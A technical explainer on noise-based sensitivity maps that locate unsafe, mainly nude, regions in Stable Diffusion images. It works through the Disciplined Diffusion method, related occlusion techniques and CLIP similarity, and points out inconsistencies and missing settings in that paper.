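# Noise-based sensitivity maps for locating unsafe content in latent diffusion models

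## Latent diffusion, image embeddings and explanation by occlusion

Text-to-image models generate pictures from written descriptions, and sometimes produce pictures that a provider does not want to show because they are sexual, violent or otherwise unfit for a general audience. Software that checks a finished picture usually returns one verdict for the whole image. A noise-based sensitivity map is meant to locate the unsafe part of an image that a check has already flagged, so that a program can edit that part and leave the rest alone.

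The method works on the latent, the compressed grid of numbers from which the model produces the image. For each block of the grid, a program adds random noise to that block alone, turns the grid into a picture, and measures how much less the picture resembles the unsafe concept. The blocks where noise lowers the resemblance most mark the region to edit. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most fully developed version, as one stage in a defence for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

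### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

A 512 × 512 colour image holds 786,432 numbers, three per pixel, and most of that information is detail too fine to notice. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first trained an autoencoder (usually called a VAE, for variational autoencoder) to compress images. Its encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a latent $z = E(x)$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds an image $\tilde{x} = D(z)$. They then trained the image generator on latents instead of pixels.

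The latent keeps the layout of the picture. The encoder turns an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into a grid of height $h$ and width $w$, with several numbers, or channels, at each position. Both sides shrink by the same factor, $f = H/h = W/w$. Earlier systems arranged the compressed image as a one-dimensional sequence. Rombach and colleagues kept the two dimensions because that let them compress less and reconstruct better. This also helps with localisation, because each position in the latent corresponds to a place in the picture.

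Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, gives a downsampling factor of 8 and four latent channels. A 512 × 512 image therefore has a latent of 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384 numbers, and each latent position lines up with a square of 8 × 8 pixels. A latent patch is a square block of neighbouring positions, taken across all four channels. With a grid size of $N$, $N \times N$ patches cover the latent, and each patch is $64/N$ positions wide and lines up with a square $512/N$ pixels wide. For example, when $N = 8$, a patch holds 256 numbers and lines up with 64 × 64 pixels, one sixty-fourth of the image. This alignment is only geometric, because the decoder mixes neighbouring positions and a change at one position can show up outside its own square.

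Compressing an image by a factor of 48 also loses detail. In notes on this autoencoder, the developer madebyollin describes the decoder as generating new detail to fill the gaps. Encoding and then decoding an image therefore changes it slightly, even if the latent is not modified in between.

Generation starts from the text. A text encoder converts the prompt $p$ into an embedding $f_\varphi(p)$, a set of vectors that represents its meaning. The program then fills a latent $z_T$ with pure random noise and removes the noise in $T$ steps. At each step a network called a U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent, and the program subtracts a share of it. The formula that Zhang and colleagues give for one step comes to

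$$z_{t-1} = \frac{z_t - c_t\,\hat{\epsilon}_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad c_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}_t$ is the noise that the U-Net predicts from the current latent, the step number and the text embedding, $c_t$ sets the share of it to subtract, $\alpha_t$ is a constant a little below 1 that the designers fix in advance for each step, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of those constants from the first up to the $t$-th. (The paper prints the product as running from $t$ to $T$, which looks like a slip. The formula also omits the fresh noise that the original diffusion sampler adds back at each step.) The U-Net acquires this ability in training, where the trainers add known noise to the latents of real images and penalise the squared error of its prediction. The prompt has its effect through cross-attention, a type of layer that lets the text embedding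 influence every position of the latent.

After the last denoising step, a single pass through the decoder turns $z_0$ into the image. CompVis evaluated its models with 50 steps, so decoding a latent again takes far less computation than generating a new image. A sensitivity map depends on this because it needs a separate decoding for every patch.

Newer models keep the same arrangement. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 has 8 billion parameters and a different training method, but still works in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder. madebyollin reports that this autoencoder has 16 channels, up from four in the old one, and compresses by a factor of 12. These figures imply that each latent position still covers 8 × 8 pixels, with four times as many numbers to describe them.

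### CLIP and cosine similarity

CLIP provides a way to measure how closely a picture resembles an unsafe concept, by representing images and texts as vectors in the same space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts, and trained an image network and a text network together. Each training batch held 32,768 real image-text pairs, out of about 1.07 billion possible pairings of its images and texts. Training raised the similarity between the vectors in real pairs and lowered it for all other pairings.

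The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so the formula reduces to its numerator, the dot product.

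In practice, the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption is far below 1. When Zhang and colleagues had Stable Diffusion illustrate captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the average similarity between caption and picture was 24.56 on a scale that apparently multiplies the cosine by 100, so about 0.25. On one set of adversarial prompts, the undefended model averaged 21.77 and the model with the full defence averaged 15.23. Even suppressing nearly all the explicit content therefore moved the cosine by less than 0.07. Noise in a single patch will usually move it by less than that, and a drop of 0.01 or 0.02 may well be large.

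CLIP's text encoder guides Stable Diffusion during generation. Its image encoder then scores the generated image against a reference embedding $r$, which represents the unsafe concept. The image encoder returns a single vector for the whole image, and that vector doesn't show which part of the image made it similar to $r$.

### Filters that judge the whole image

The safety filter that ships with Stable Diffusion uses these parts too. Boykis (2022) traced its steps after it blocked a harmless picture of a dolphin. The filter computes the CLIP embedding of the finished image and compares it with 17 fixed vectors for sensitive concepts. If any cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the user gets a black square instead of the image.

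How often such filters go wrong depends heavily on the filter and the prompt. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) counted 4,620 black images, or 1.76 per cent, in a large set generated from ordinary nouns and other terms. Some were blocked correctly, but others came from terms like "System Clock". Harmless prompts that sound risky are blocked much more often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, wrote such prompts and found that FLUX1.1-Pro, a commercial model that blacks out suspect images, refused 62 per cent of those in the sexual-content category. Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its add-on checker refused only 7.5 per cent. But the same checker caught just 16.5 per cent of the prompts that did ask for sexual content, and about 60 per cent of those prompts produced an image that a panel of three vision-language models judged harmful. Zhang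 and colleagues cite a false-positive rate as high as 99 per cent from earlier work, well above the highest refusal rate Cheng and colleagues found for harmless prompts in the sexual-content category, which was 68 per cent. As early as 2023, the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* rejected the built-in checker as a measuring tool because of its many false positives, but accepted it as a way to warn users.

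A filter that blocks whole images makes the user lose a harmless image when it is mistaken, and even when it is right, the user loses the background, the other figures and everything else that was fine. Zhang and colleagues also object that a plain yes or no gives a persistent user feedback about where the filter's boundary lies. Editing only the unsafe region would ease all of these problems if the map locates that region correctly. If the map is wrong, the program blurs a harmless area and shows the user the explicit part, which is worse than replacing the whole image with a black square.

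"Unsafe" in this work mostly means nudity. Zhang and colleagues define their target broadly, as sexual, violent or otherwise inappropriate content, but almost all their evidence concerns sexual images. They used the 931 nudity-related prompts from the I2P benchmark, along with other sets of sexually explicit prompts, and their main measure is the number of exposed body parts that the NudeNet detector finds. Nudity is a favourable case for localisation because exposed skin occupies a definite area of the picture. With some other kinds of harm, there may be no such area to find. Cheng and colleagues point out that violent or sexual images are usually recognisable on their own, whereas an image that violates privacy or discriminates against a group can look harmless until one reads the prompt.

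### Occlusion

A whole-image score can still yield a location if one damages the image in different places and watches the score. Researchers call this occlusion. Let $s(x)$ be the score of image $x$, and let $x_{\setminus R}$ be the same image with region $R$ covered up. The importance of the region is the fall in the score:

$$\text{importance}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

Moving the cover across the image and recording how far the score falls at each position gives a heat map. The procedure needs no access to the scoring network's internals.

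Explanation by occlusion comes from work on image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over test images and recorded the output at each position to find out whether a classifier was locating the object it named or relying on the surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. Occlusion finds what the score depends on, which may not be what a person would point to. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) credits Zhou and colleagues with replacing the grey square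 with a patch of random pixel values in 2014, a variant closer to the present method.

Covering one region at a time can miss regions that contribute to the score. Suppose an image contains two nude figures and either one is enough to keep the score high. Covering either figure alone hardly changes the score because the other is still visible, so both appear unimportant.

Covering many regions at once, in random combinations, gets around this. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generated $K$ random masks $M_1, \dots, M_K$, multiplied the image by each, and averaged the masks with the resulting scores as weights:

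$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(x \odot M_k)\,M_k(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $M_k(\lambda)$ is the fraction of its brightness that mask $k$ lets through, $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average of that fraction, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A pixel is rated important if the score tends to be high in the copies where it stays visible. In the example of the two figures, the score drops sharply in copies where the mask hides both, so both figures get more weight than the background. Petsiuk and colleagues drew coarse masks of 7 × 7 cells, enlarged them smoothly to the size of the image and shifted them at random. They avoided switching pixels on and off independently because tiny scattered changes can cause large, spurious shifts in a classifier's output.

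Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE by removing or restoring pixels in order of their supposed importance, and it did better than a sliding grey window on both tests. It also took more computation, with 4,000 masks per image for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, against 441 positions for the 64-pixel window in the same comparison (moving 8 pixels at a time and staying inside a 224-pixel image). The map was sometimes noisy, as they acknowledge, because it is an average over a random sample of masks.

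Every version of occlusion replaces what it removes with something else, and the replacement can also affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a blank canvas, which a classifier may label a balloon. A grey square in the middle of a photograph is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the square itself may cause part of the fall in the score. This is a reason to put the noise into the latent. The decoder was trained to produce locally realistic pictures, so its output from a noisy patch might pass for another piece of the same image. But it was trained on the latents of intact images, so a latent with one block of noise in it is also unlike its training data.

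## How a noise-based sensitivity map is computed

Before generating an image, Disciplined Diffusion compares the user's prompt with stored examples of safe and unsafe prompts and computes a safety score. If the prompt passes, Stable Diffusion generates the image and the user receives it unaltered. If it fails, the system still generates the image, but maps where the unsafe content appears to be and blurs those regions before returning it. Zhang and colleagues call everything after the failed check Re-encoding Localization. Because the check uses only the prompt, an image that reaches this stage may be harmless.

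Earlier work also located unwanted content by damaging a finished picture and scoring it again. In *Ensuring Visual Commonsense Morality for Text-to-Image Generation*, Park, Moon and Kim (2022) trained a classifier on written descriptions of moral and immoral acts and used CLIP to apply it to images. They then hid random regions of Stable Diffusion's pictures, as in RISE, and blurred or repainted the regions that led the classifier to rate a picture as immoral. In their examples, the maps highlight cigarettes, blood and a gun. Disciplined Diffusion adds noise to the latent instead of covering pixels, disturbs one patch at a time instead of random combinations, and scores the result against a reference embedding instead of using a trained classifier.

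### Adding noise to one patch

Stable Diffusion first runs to the end and produces the provisional image $x^{(0)}$. The encoder compresses this image into a latent $z^{(0)} = E(x^{(0)})$. The program then divides the latent into $N \times N$ patches that don't overlap. For the patch in row $i$ and column $j$, it computes

$$z_{ij}^{\oplus} = z^{(0)} + \beta\,(M_{ij} \odot \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

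The symbols have these meanings:

- $z_{ij}^{\oplus}$ is the latent with noise in patch $(i,j)$.
- $M_{ij}$ is an array of the same shape as the latent, with 1 at every position and channel inside the patch and 0 everywhere else.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise, also of the same shape. Each entry comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so $M_{ij}$ sets the noise to zero outside the patch.
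- $\beta$ is the noise strength. It has nothing to do with the constants $\beta_t$ that Zhang and colleagues use for the denoising schedule.

Every noisy latent starts from the same $z^{(0)}$, so noise doesn't build up from patch to patch. With $N = 4$ and a 512 × 512 image, each noisy latent differs from the original in 1,024 of its 16,384 numbers. The noise is added to the patch's existing values, whereas a grey square replaces whatever it covers. If $\beta$ is small, the patch may therefore decode to almost the same picture as before.

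Whether the noise is small depends on the scale of the latent. Rombach and colleagues divide the encoder's output by its estimated standard deviation, so that the U-Net's input has a standard deviation of 1. In the *Diffusers documentation*, for Hugging Face's library for running these models, this step is a multiplication by 0.18215, which the library undoes before decoding. The encoder's raw output must therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.5. With $\beta = 1$, the noise has the same standard deviation as a rescaled latent, but only 18 per cent of that of a raw one. Zhang and colleagues write $z^{(0)} = E(x^{(0)})$ with no scaling factor, which suggests that they add the noise to the raw latent, though they don't discuss the point.

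### Measuring the drop in similarity

The decoder turns each noisy latent into a picture, $\hat{x}_{ij} = D(z_{ij}^{\oplus})$, and CLIP's image encoder $f_I$ turns that picture into a vector. The value recorded for the patch is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \max\left\{0,\; S\big(f_I(x^{(0)}),\, r\big) - S\big(f_I(\hat{x}_{ij}),\, r\big)\right\}$$

where $S$ is the CLIP similarity between two vectors and $r$ is the reference embedding, a weighted average of the stored unsafe prompts closest to the user's own. The difference is positive if the picture resembles the unsafe concept less after the noise than before it. Taking the maximum with 0 turns any negative difference into 0.

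(In the paper, the embedding of the original image also carries the subscript $ij$. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the original is the same for every patch.)

In pseudocode, the computation looks like this:

```
x0 = generate(prompt)                  # provisional image, not shown to the user
z  = encode(x0)
s0 = similarity(clip_image(x0), r)     # computed once

for i in 1..N:
    for j in 1..N:
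        noise = random_normal(shape(z))
        z_ij  = z + beta * (M[i,j] * noise)
        x_ij  = decode(z_ij)
        s_ij  = similarity(clip_image(x_ij), r)
        delta[i,j] = max(0, s0 - s_ij)

return delta                           # the sensitivity map
```

The loop draws new noise for each patch, but the formula also allows drawing $\varepsilon$ once and using each $M_{ij}$ to select its own part. The iterations are independent, so the program can process the patches in any order or in parallel.

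### An invented example

Suppose that $N = 4$ and that the provisional image has a similarity of 0.30 to the reference embedding. All the numbers here are invented, and the larger drops are probably bigger than a real image would give. After adding noise to each patch in turn, the program measures these similarities:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
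| Row 2 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Row 3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Row 4 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Subtracting each number from 0.30 gives the sensitivity map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The four patches in the middle stand out. In a 512 × 512 image, each patch corresponds to a square 128 pixels wide, so these four cover the central quarter of the picture, where the program would look for something to blur. The program measures each drop separately, so the drops aren't shares of the original similarity and can add up to more than it. Here they total 0.31, slightly more than the 0.30 the image started with.

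In the top-right patch, noise raised the similarity from 0.30 to 0.31. The difference is 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, which clipping changes to 0. The map therefore shows the same value for this patch as for the top-left one, where the noise had no effect.

Other methods keep the negative values. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues replaced patches of a photograph with plausible alternatives and recorded evidence both for and against the classifier's answer. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the label "cockatoo", while parts of its body counted against that label. Zintgraf and colleagues think the network treated those parts as evidence for "white wolf", its second-ranked label.

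A program that only has to decide what to blur doesn't need negative values. If noise over a piece of clothing makes a picture look more explicit, the clothing should stay as it is. But negative values also help show how much the similarity varies by chance. Someone who sees −0.01 in one harmless corner will not read much into +0.01 in another, but clipping hides the −0.01. Clipping can also bias an average. If two noise draws for a harmless patch give differences of +0.01 and −0.01, their average is 0, but clipping them first raises it to 0.005. A program that uses several draws should therefore average the differences before clipping.

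### The loss from encoding the image again

There is a mismatch in the formula for the drop. The original image goes straight to CLIP, but every noisy version has first passed through the encoder and the decoder, which changes an image slightly even without noise. Writing $\tilde{x} = D(E(x^{(0)}))$ for the image after this round trip, and $S(x)$ for the similarity of an image $x$ to $r$, the difference before clipping splits into two parts:

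$$S(x^{(0)}) - S(\hat{x}_{ij}) = \underbrace{S(x^{(0)}) - S(\tilde{x})}_{\text{effect of the round trip}} + \underbrace{S(\tilde{x}) - S(\hat{x}_{ij})}_{\text{effect of the noise}}$$

The round trip has the same effect on every patch, so on its own it can't change which patch ranks highest, but it does change which patches end up at 0. If the round trip in the invented example lowered the similarity by 0.01, it would have caused the entire drop in the five patches with a drop of 0.01. If it raised the similarity by 0.01, a patch where the noise caused a drop of 0.01 would show up as 0.

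No one seems to have measured this effect in CLIP similarity, but *Improved Autoencoders* measures the image loss itself. The page compares Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder with two versions that have a retrained decoder. On 5,000 COCO photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, the original had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Its structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.69. A provisional image probably loses less than these photographs did, because the same decoder produced it.

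Wu, Kolkin and colleagues (2026), in *L2P-DMD*, tested a round trip in the other direction while training a fast image generator. They decoded the generator's latents into pixels and encoded them again before computing the training signal. The generator's best FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, worsened from 3.98 to 4.37. They describe the effect as real but small. A small effect could still matter for a sensitivity map, because many of the drops are likely to be small too.

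The mismatch is easy to remove. The program could decode $z^{(0)}$ once without noise and use that picture as the baseline, which requires one more decoding. Or it could skip the encoder and keep the latent from which Stable Diffusion produced the provisional image. Decoding that latent again reproduces the same image, apart from rounding, so the effect of the round trip disappears.

### Where in the process the noise goes in

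The method adds noise to the latent of a finished image, after the encoder has recomputed that latent from pixels. By then denoising is over, and the U-Net doesn't run again. But Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that localisation takes place "during the diffusion process", and they later argue from sample pictures that the defence works while the image is still forming and is not a filter on completed images. Elsewhere they call it "localized post-processing", which does match their algorithm.

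Their argument rests on the sample pictures. In one, two partly nude figures have become two fully clothed ones, and in others the composition has changed substantially. The published algorithm can't make these changes, because its last step copies pixels from the provisional image or from a blurred copy of it. The samples may come from a different version of the system, or from a step that the paper leaves out. Either way, they are poor evidence about the method as written.

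Running the same procedure during denoising would be much harder. At an early step the latent is still mostly noise, so decoding it gives CLIP little to recognise. The remaining steps would also remove some of the added noise and perhaps repaint the patch. To measure the noise's effect on the final picture, the program would have to finish denoising separately for each patch. That could take dozens of U-Net passes per patch, where the published method needs one decoding.

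A map computed early in denoising has an advantage, because the model can still generate something else. *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) locates harmful content this way, also on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It trains a classifier to recognise harmful content in a latent that is still noisy, given the step number. At each step, Grad-CAM uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each position in the latent contributes to the harmful class. If the overall level passes a threshold, the program marks the highest-scoring positions and changes the U-Net's noise prediction, with different strengths inside and outside the marked area. Denoising then continues from the altered latent. A system like this could plausibly turn a nude figure into a clothed one, but it needs the extra classifier and has to compute gradients whenever it steers.

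### What the method needs access to

To compute the map, a program needs the provisional image, the encoder, the decoder, CLIP's image encoder and the reference embedding. It runs the three networks only forwards, without computing gradients, reading the U-Net's attention maps or retraining any part of Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues write at one point that their system "operates on attention embeddings", but no step of the localisation algorithm uses them. The system's check on the prompt does rely on two small networks that they trained on labelled prompts.

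One practical reason to encode the image again instead of keeping the generator's own latent is that the procedure then needs only pixels. The image could in principle come from anywhere, including a commercial generator whose internals are secret, and a moderator could map it with Stable Diffusion's public autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and re-encoding would probably lose more of an image that a different decoder had produced.

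### Settings missing from the paper

The formulas define the method, but someone who wants to run it also needs numbers, and Zhang and colleagues leave out the most important ones:

- The grid size $N$. They write only that "a coarse grid provides sufficient spatial resolution" to separate harmful regions from the rest.
- The noise strength $\beta$. Even a reported value would be ambiguous unless they also stated whether the latent was raw or rescaled.
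- The number of noise draws per patch. The formula contains a single $\varepsilon$ and no average, so one draw is the natural reading.
- The running time. They estimate that localisation adds a small multiple of the time it takes to generate one image, and a few sentences later call the extra cost negligible. They give no measurement for either statement.

They also don't name the version of CLIP's image encoder, although different versions produce different embeddings and therefore different drops.

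Zhang and colleagues tried five thresholds for the prompt check on four sets of prompts, and varied the number of stored prompts that the check retrieves. They chose a threshold of 0.05 and 11 retrieved prompts. They also tested the system without localisation and with localisation alone, but they report no experiment that varies $N$ or $\beta$.

Zintgraf and colleagues reported a method of this type more fully. They used patches 10 pixels wide, showed how the maps changed with other widths, and took 10 samples per patch after finding that more made no significant difference. Processing one image took 20, 30 or 70 minutes on average, depending on the classifier.

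Without such details, readers cannot tell whether Disciplined Diffusion's results depend on a careful choice of $N$ and $\beta$ or would hold for a wide range of values. Anyone rebuilding the localisation stage has to find workable settings by trial and error, with no published similarity drops to compare against.

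## The reference embedding against which images are scored

The regions a sensitivity map highlights depend on what the reference embedding $r$ represents. If $r$ represents nudity alone, the map should highlight nudity, but if $r$ also partly encodes oil painting or bedrooms, the map can highlight brushwork or bed linen too.

### From the prompt to the reference embedding

In Disciplined Diffusion, a small network $g$ maps the CLIP embedding $h$ of the user's prompt to another vector, $q = g(h)$. Zhang and colleagues added $g$ because CLIP was not trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and retraining it would have taken far more resources. They trained $g$ without images, on prompts labelled "malicious" or "benign". According to their pseudocode, training pulls each prompt's vector towards that of the most similar prompt with the same label and away from those of prompts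 with the other label. (The loss in their main text has the opposite sign, which works only if its "similarities" are distances.)

The system keeps its bank of stored prompts as vectors from $g$ too, each with a category such as violence, sexual content or benign. It retrieves the $K$ harmful entries closest to $q$, with vectors $b_1, \dots, b_K$, and averages them:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, b_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(q, b_k)/\gamma)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(q, b_\ell)/\gamma)}$$

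The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1, and entries closer to the prompt get larger weights. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much larger. Suppose $K = 2$ and the two entries have cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the prompt. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so $r$ is nearly a copy of the closer entry. With $\gamma = 1$, they are 0.60 and 0.40, and as $\gamma$ grows further, $r$ approaches the plain average of the two entries. Zhang and colleagues report neither their value of $\gamma$ nor the size of the bank.

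### Which prompts reach localisation

For the check on the prompt, the system also retrieves the $K$ nearest benign entries. It condenses the prompt's similarities to each group into a single number, and a second small network combines the two numbers into one output $u$. The safety score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and should be high for harmless prompts. According to the formulas, an image goes to localisation if $s$ is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{safe}}$.

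The reported results don't fit this rule. Raising the threshold should send more prompts to localisation, but the share of I2P prompts sent there fell from 98 to 91 per cent as the threshold rose from 0.05 to 0.25. Zhang and colleagues also describe a borderline prompt about a man licking a woman's hair. Its nearest harmful entry is explicit, apparently because of the word "licking", but the prompt's score "falls below" the threshold and the system correctly leaves the image alone. Under the published rule, that score would have triggered localisation.

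Both results make sense if the score in their code measures harm, so that prompts above the threshold go to localisation. In that case their threshold of 0.05 is very cautious, and a fair number of harmless images may get a map. They report the share of prompts sent to localisation for four adversarial sets but not for ordinary prompts.

### The number of neighbours

Zhang and colleagues varied $K$ on one of the adversarial sets and found that the defence worked best near $K = 11$. They judged this by the nudity removal rate (the percentage fall in NudeNet's count of exposed body parts, relative to the undefended model) and by the CLIP similarity between prompt and image.

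They explain the result with one clearly explicit prompt. Its nearest harmful entry had a cosine similarity of 0.59, so even $K = 1$ finds something relevant. But they write that using about three neighbours or fewer covers too little of the unsafe concept, which makes the score unreliable and the mask imprecise. At $K = 11$, the similarities ranged from about 0.6 down to 0.2. From about $K = 20$, the additional entries had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.17 and overlapped with harmless content.

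The study doesn't isolate the effect of $K$ on the map, because $K$ changes both the safety score and $r$, and neither of the study's measures compares the mask with the true location of the nudity. The effect on $r$ also depends on the missing value of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an entry with a similarity of 0.1 gets less than one hundredth of the weight of an entry at 0.59. Adding a dozen such entries would hardly change $r$, so any harm from a large $K$ would have to come through the safety score. With $\gamma = 1$, the weaker entry gets about 60 per cent of the stronger one's weight, so adding a dozen would dilute $r$.

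### A mismatch between the two spaces

Every vector in the average has passed through $g$, so $r$ lies in $g$'s output space. The images pass through CLIP's image encoder, which Zhang and colleagues did not modify. They then compute the similarity between $r$ and each image's embedding, and it isn't clear that this number means anything.

At a minimum, both vectors need the same number of entries, and the paper doesn't give the output size of $g$. Even if the sizes match, the training of $g$ doesn't fix how its space is oriented relative to CLIP's. Let $Q$ be any rotation, and replace $g$ with a version that rotates every output by $Q$. For any two prompts,

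$$\cos(Qb_i, Qb_j) = \cos(b_i, b_j)$$

so the training loss, the retrieved neighbours, the weights and the safety score all stay the same. The reference embedding becomes $Qr$, however, and in general $\cos(f_I(x), Qr)$ differs from $\cos(f_I(x), r)$. Two networks that are equally good by every measure used in training could therefore give different maps of the same image. *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (2026) makes the same point about rotations in models that embed several types of data, and *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that a leftover freedom in learned embeddings can make their cosine similarities arbitrary.

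In practice, the orientation would depend partly on the network's random starting weights. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, randomly initialised one network 25 different ways and fed each version the same data. Each version's outputs occupied a different narrow cone.

If $r$ were meaningless, the method would still produce a map, so the failure would not be visible. In 768 dimensions, the size of the embeddings in the CLIP model ViT-L/14, a random vector typically has a cosine of about ±0.04 with any given vector. Adding noise to a patch would still change the image's cosine with $r$ slightly, and some patch would still show the largest drop. The map would then mark patches where noise changes the image embedding a lot and happens to move it away from $r$, whether or not they contain anything unsafe.

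There are several ways in which the similarity could be meaningful:

- The network $g$ might make only a small correction to $h$, so that its outputs stay close to CLIP's text embeddings.
- The program might pass the image embeddings through $g$ as well. But $g$ learned only from text, and image embeddings would be off-distribution inputs.
- The program might use $g$ only to choose and weight the neighbours, and then average their original CLIP embeddings: $r = \sum_k w_k h_k$. This is the simplest repair and requires no new training.

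The paper would need to specify the structure of $g$, which vectors are averaged, and whether image embeddings pass through $g$ to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant without $g$, which has no mismatch and performed worse, but removing $g$ also changes the check on the prompt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

Training with images can align a reshaped text space with the image space. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), applying a learned matrix to CLIP's text embeddings brought them closer to the image embeddings on three of four datasets. Reshaping CLIP for safety can reduce its accuracy even when the training data includes images. Safe-CLIP was fine-tuned from CLIP on safe and unsafe image-text pairs, with extra loss terms to keep safe embeddings near their original positions. According to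 *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025), Safe-CLIP's accuracy at classifying images without task-specific training still fell by about 22 per cent.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

Even if $r$ lies in CLIP's text space, CLIP places images and texts in separate regions. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions, and found that the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, on a sphere where the maximum distance is 2. They attribute this gap to the two encoders' embeddings occupying different cones before training, and found that CLIP's training preserves it.

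This gap helps explain the low similarity between a picture and its own caption. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, compared ten famous paintings with their titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 against its own title and between 0.03 and 0.20 against the other titles. An image of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18, sometimes higher than a painting paired with the wrong title.

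The gap matters less for a sensitivity map than for a filter with a fixed threshold, because a constant offset cancels when one similarity is subtracted from another. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, provide a way to see this. Across several versions of CLIP and the similar model SigLIP, they found that a single direction accounts for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the image and text centres. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 in that direction, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the image embeddings before and after the noise. With $e$, $e'$ and $r$ all scaled to length 1, one can split each similarity into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it (marked $\perp$). The drop is then

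$$\cos(e, r) - \cos(e', r) = (e_\perp - e'_\perp)\cdot r_\perp + (e\cdot v - e'\cdot v)(r \cdot v)$$

All images have a similar position along $v$. This shared position contributes equally to both similarities and cancels in the difference, which leaves only the movement along $v$ that the noise causes. That movement could still hide a real drop in similarity. With an invented value of $r \cdot v = -0.4$, for example, a shift of 0.025 along $v$ towards the text side raises the similarity by 0.01 and offsets a drop of the same size.

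When one image is compared with several texts, each text has its own value of $r \cdot v$. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average image offset before classifying pictures, 27 per cent of the predictions changed. A map avoids this problem because it compares many versions of one image with a single $r$.

### Choosing what the reference represents

Because Disciplined Diffusion takes its reference from whole prompts, $r$ can encode more than the unsafe concept. A request for a classical painting of a nude in a forest will probably retrieve other prompts about paintings, and their average keeps what they have in common. CLIP embeddings can carry this kind of information about style. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to rebuild pictures from CLIP image embeddings, and its variations on a surrealist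 painting were also surrealist. Zhang and colleagues observe that the I2P prompts often lead to nudity through artistic or mythological framing, so the problem may well affect their tests.

Style and setting would distort the map in different ways. A painterly style covers the whole picture, so noise in any patch might remove a little of it and raise the map's values everywhere. A bed or a forest occupies a definite area, so the map could show a false peak there.

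A fixed text concept keeps the style of the user's prompt out of the reference. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) scores decoded images against the single word "nudity", embedding both with the same CLIP model. Using the same reference for every request also makes drops in score easier to compare across images. But the operator has to list the unsafe concepts in advance, and a single word may miss content that a fuller description would cover.

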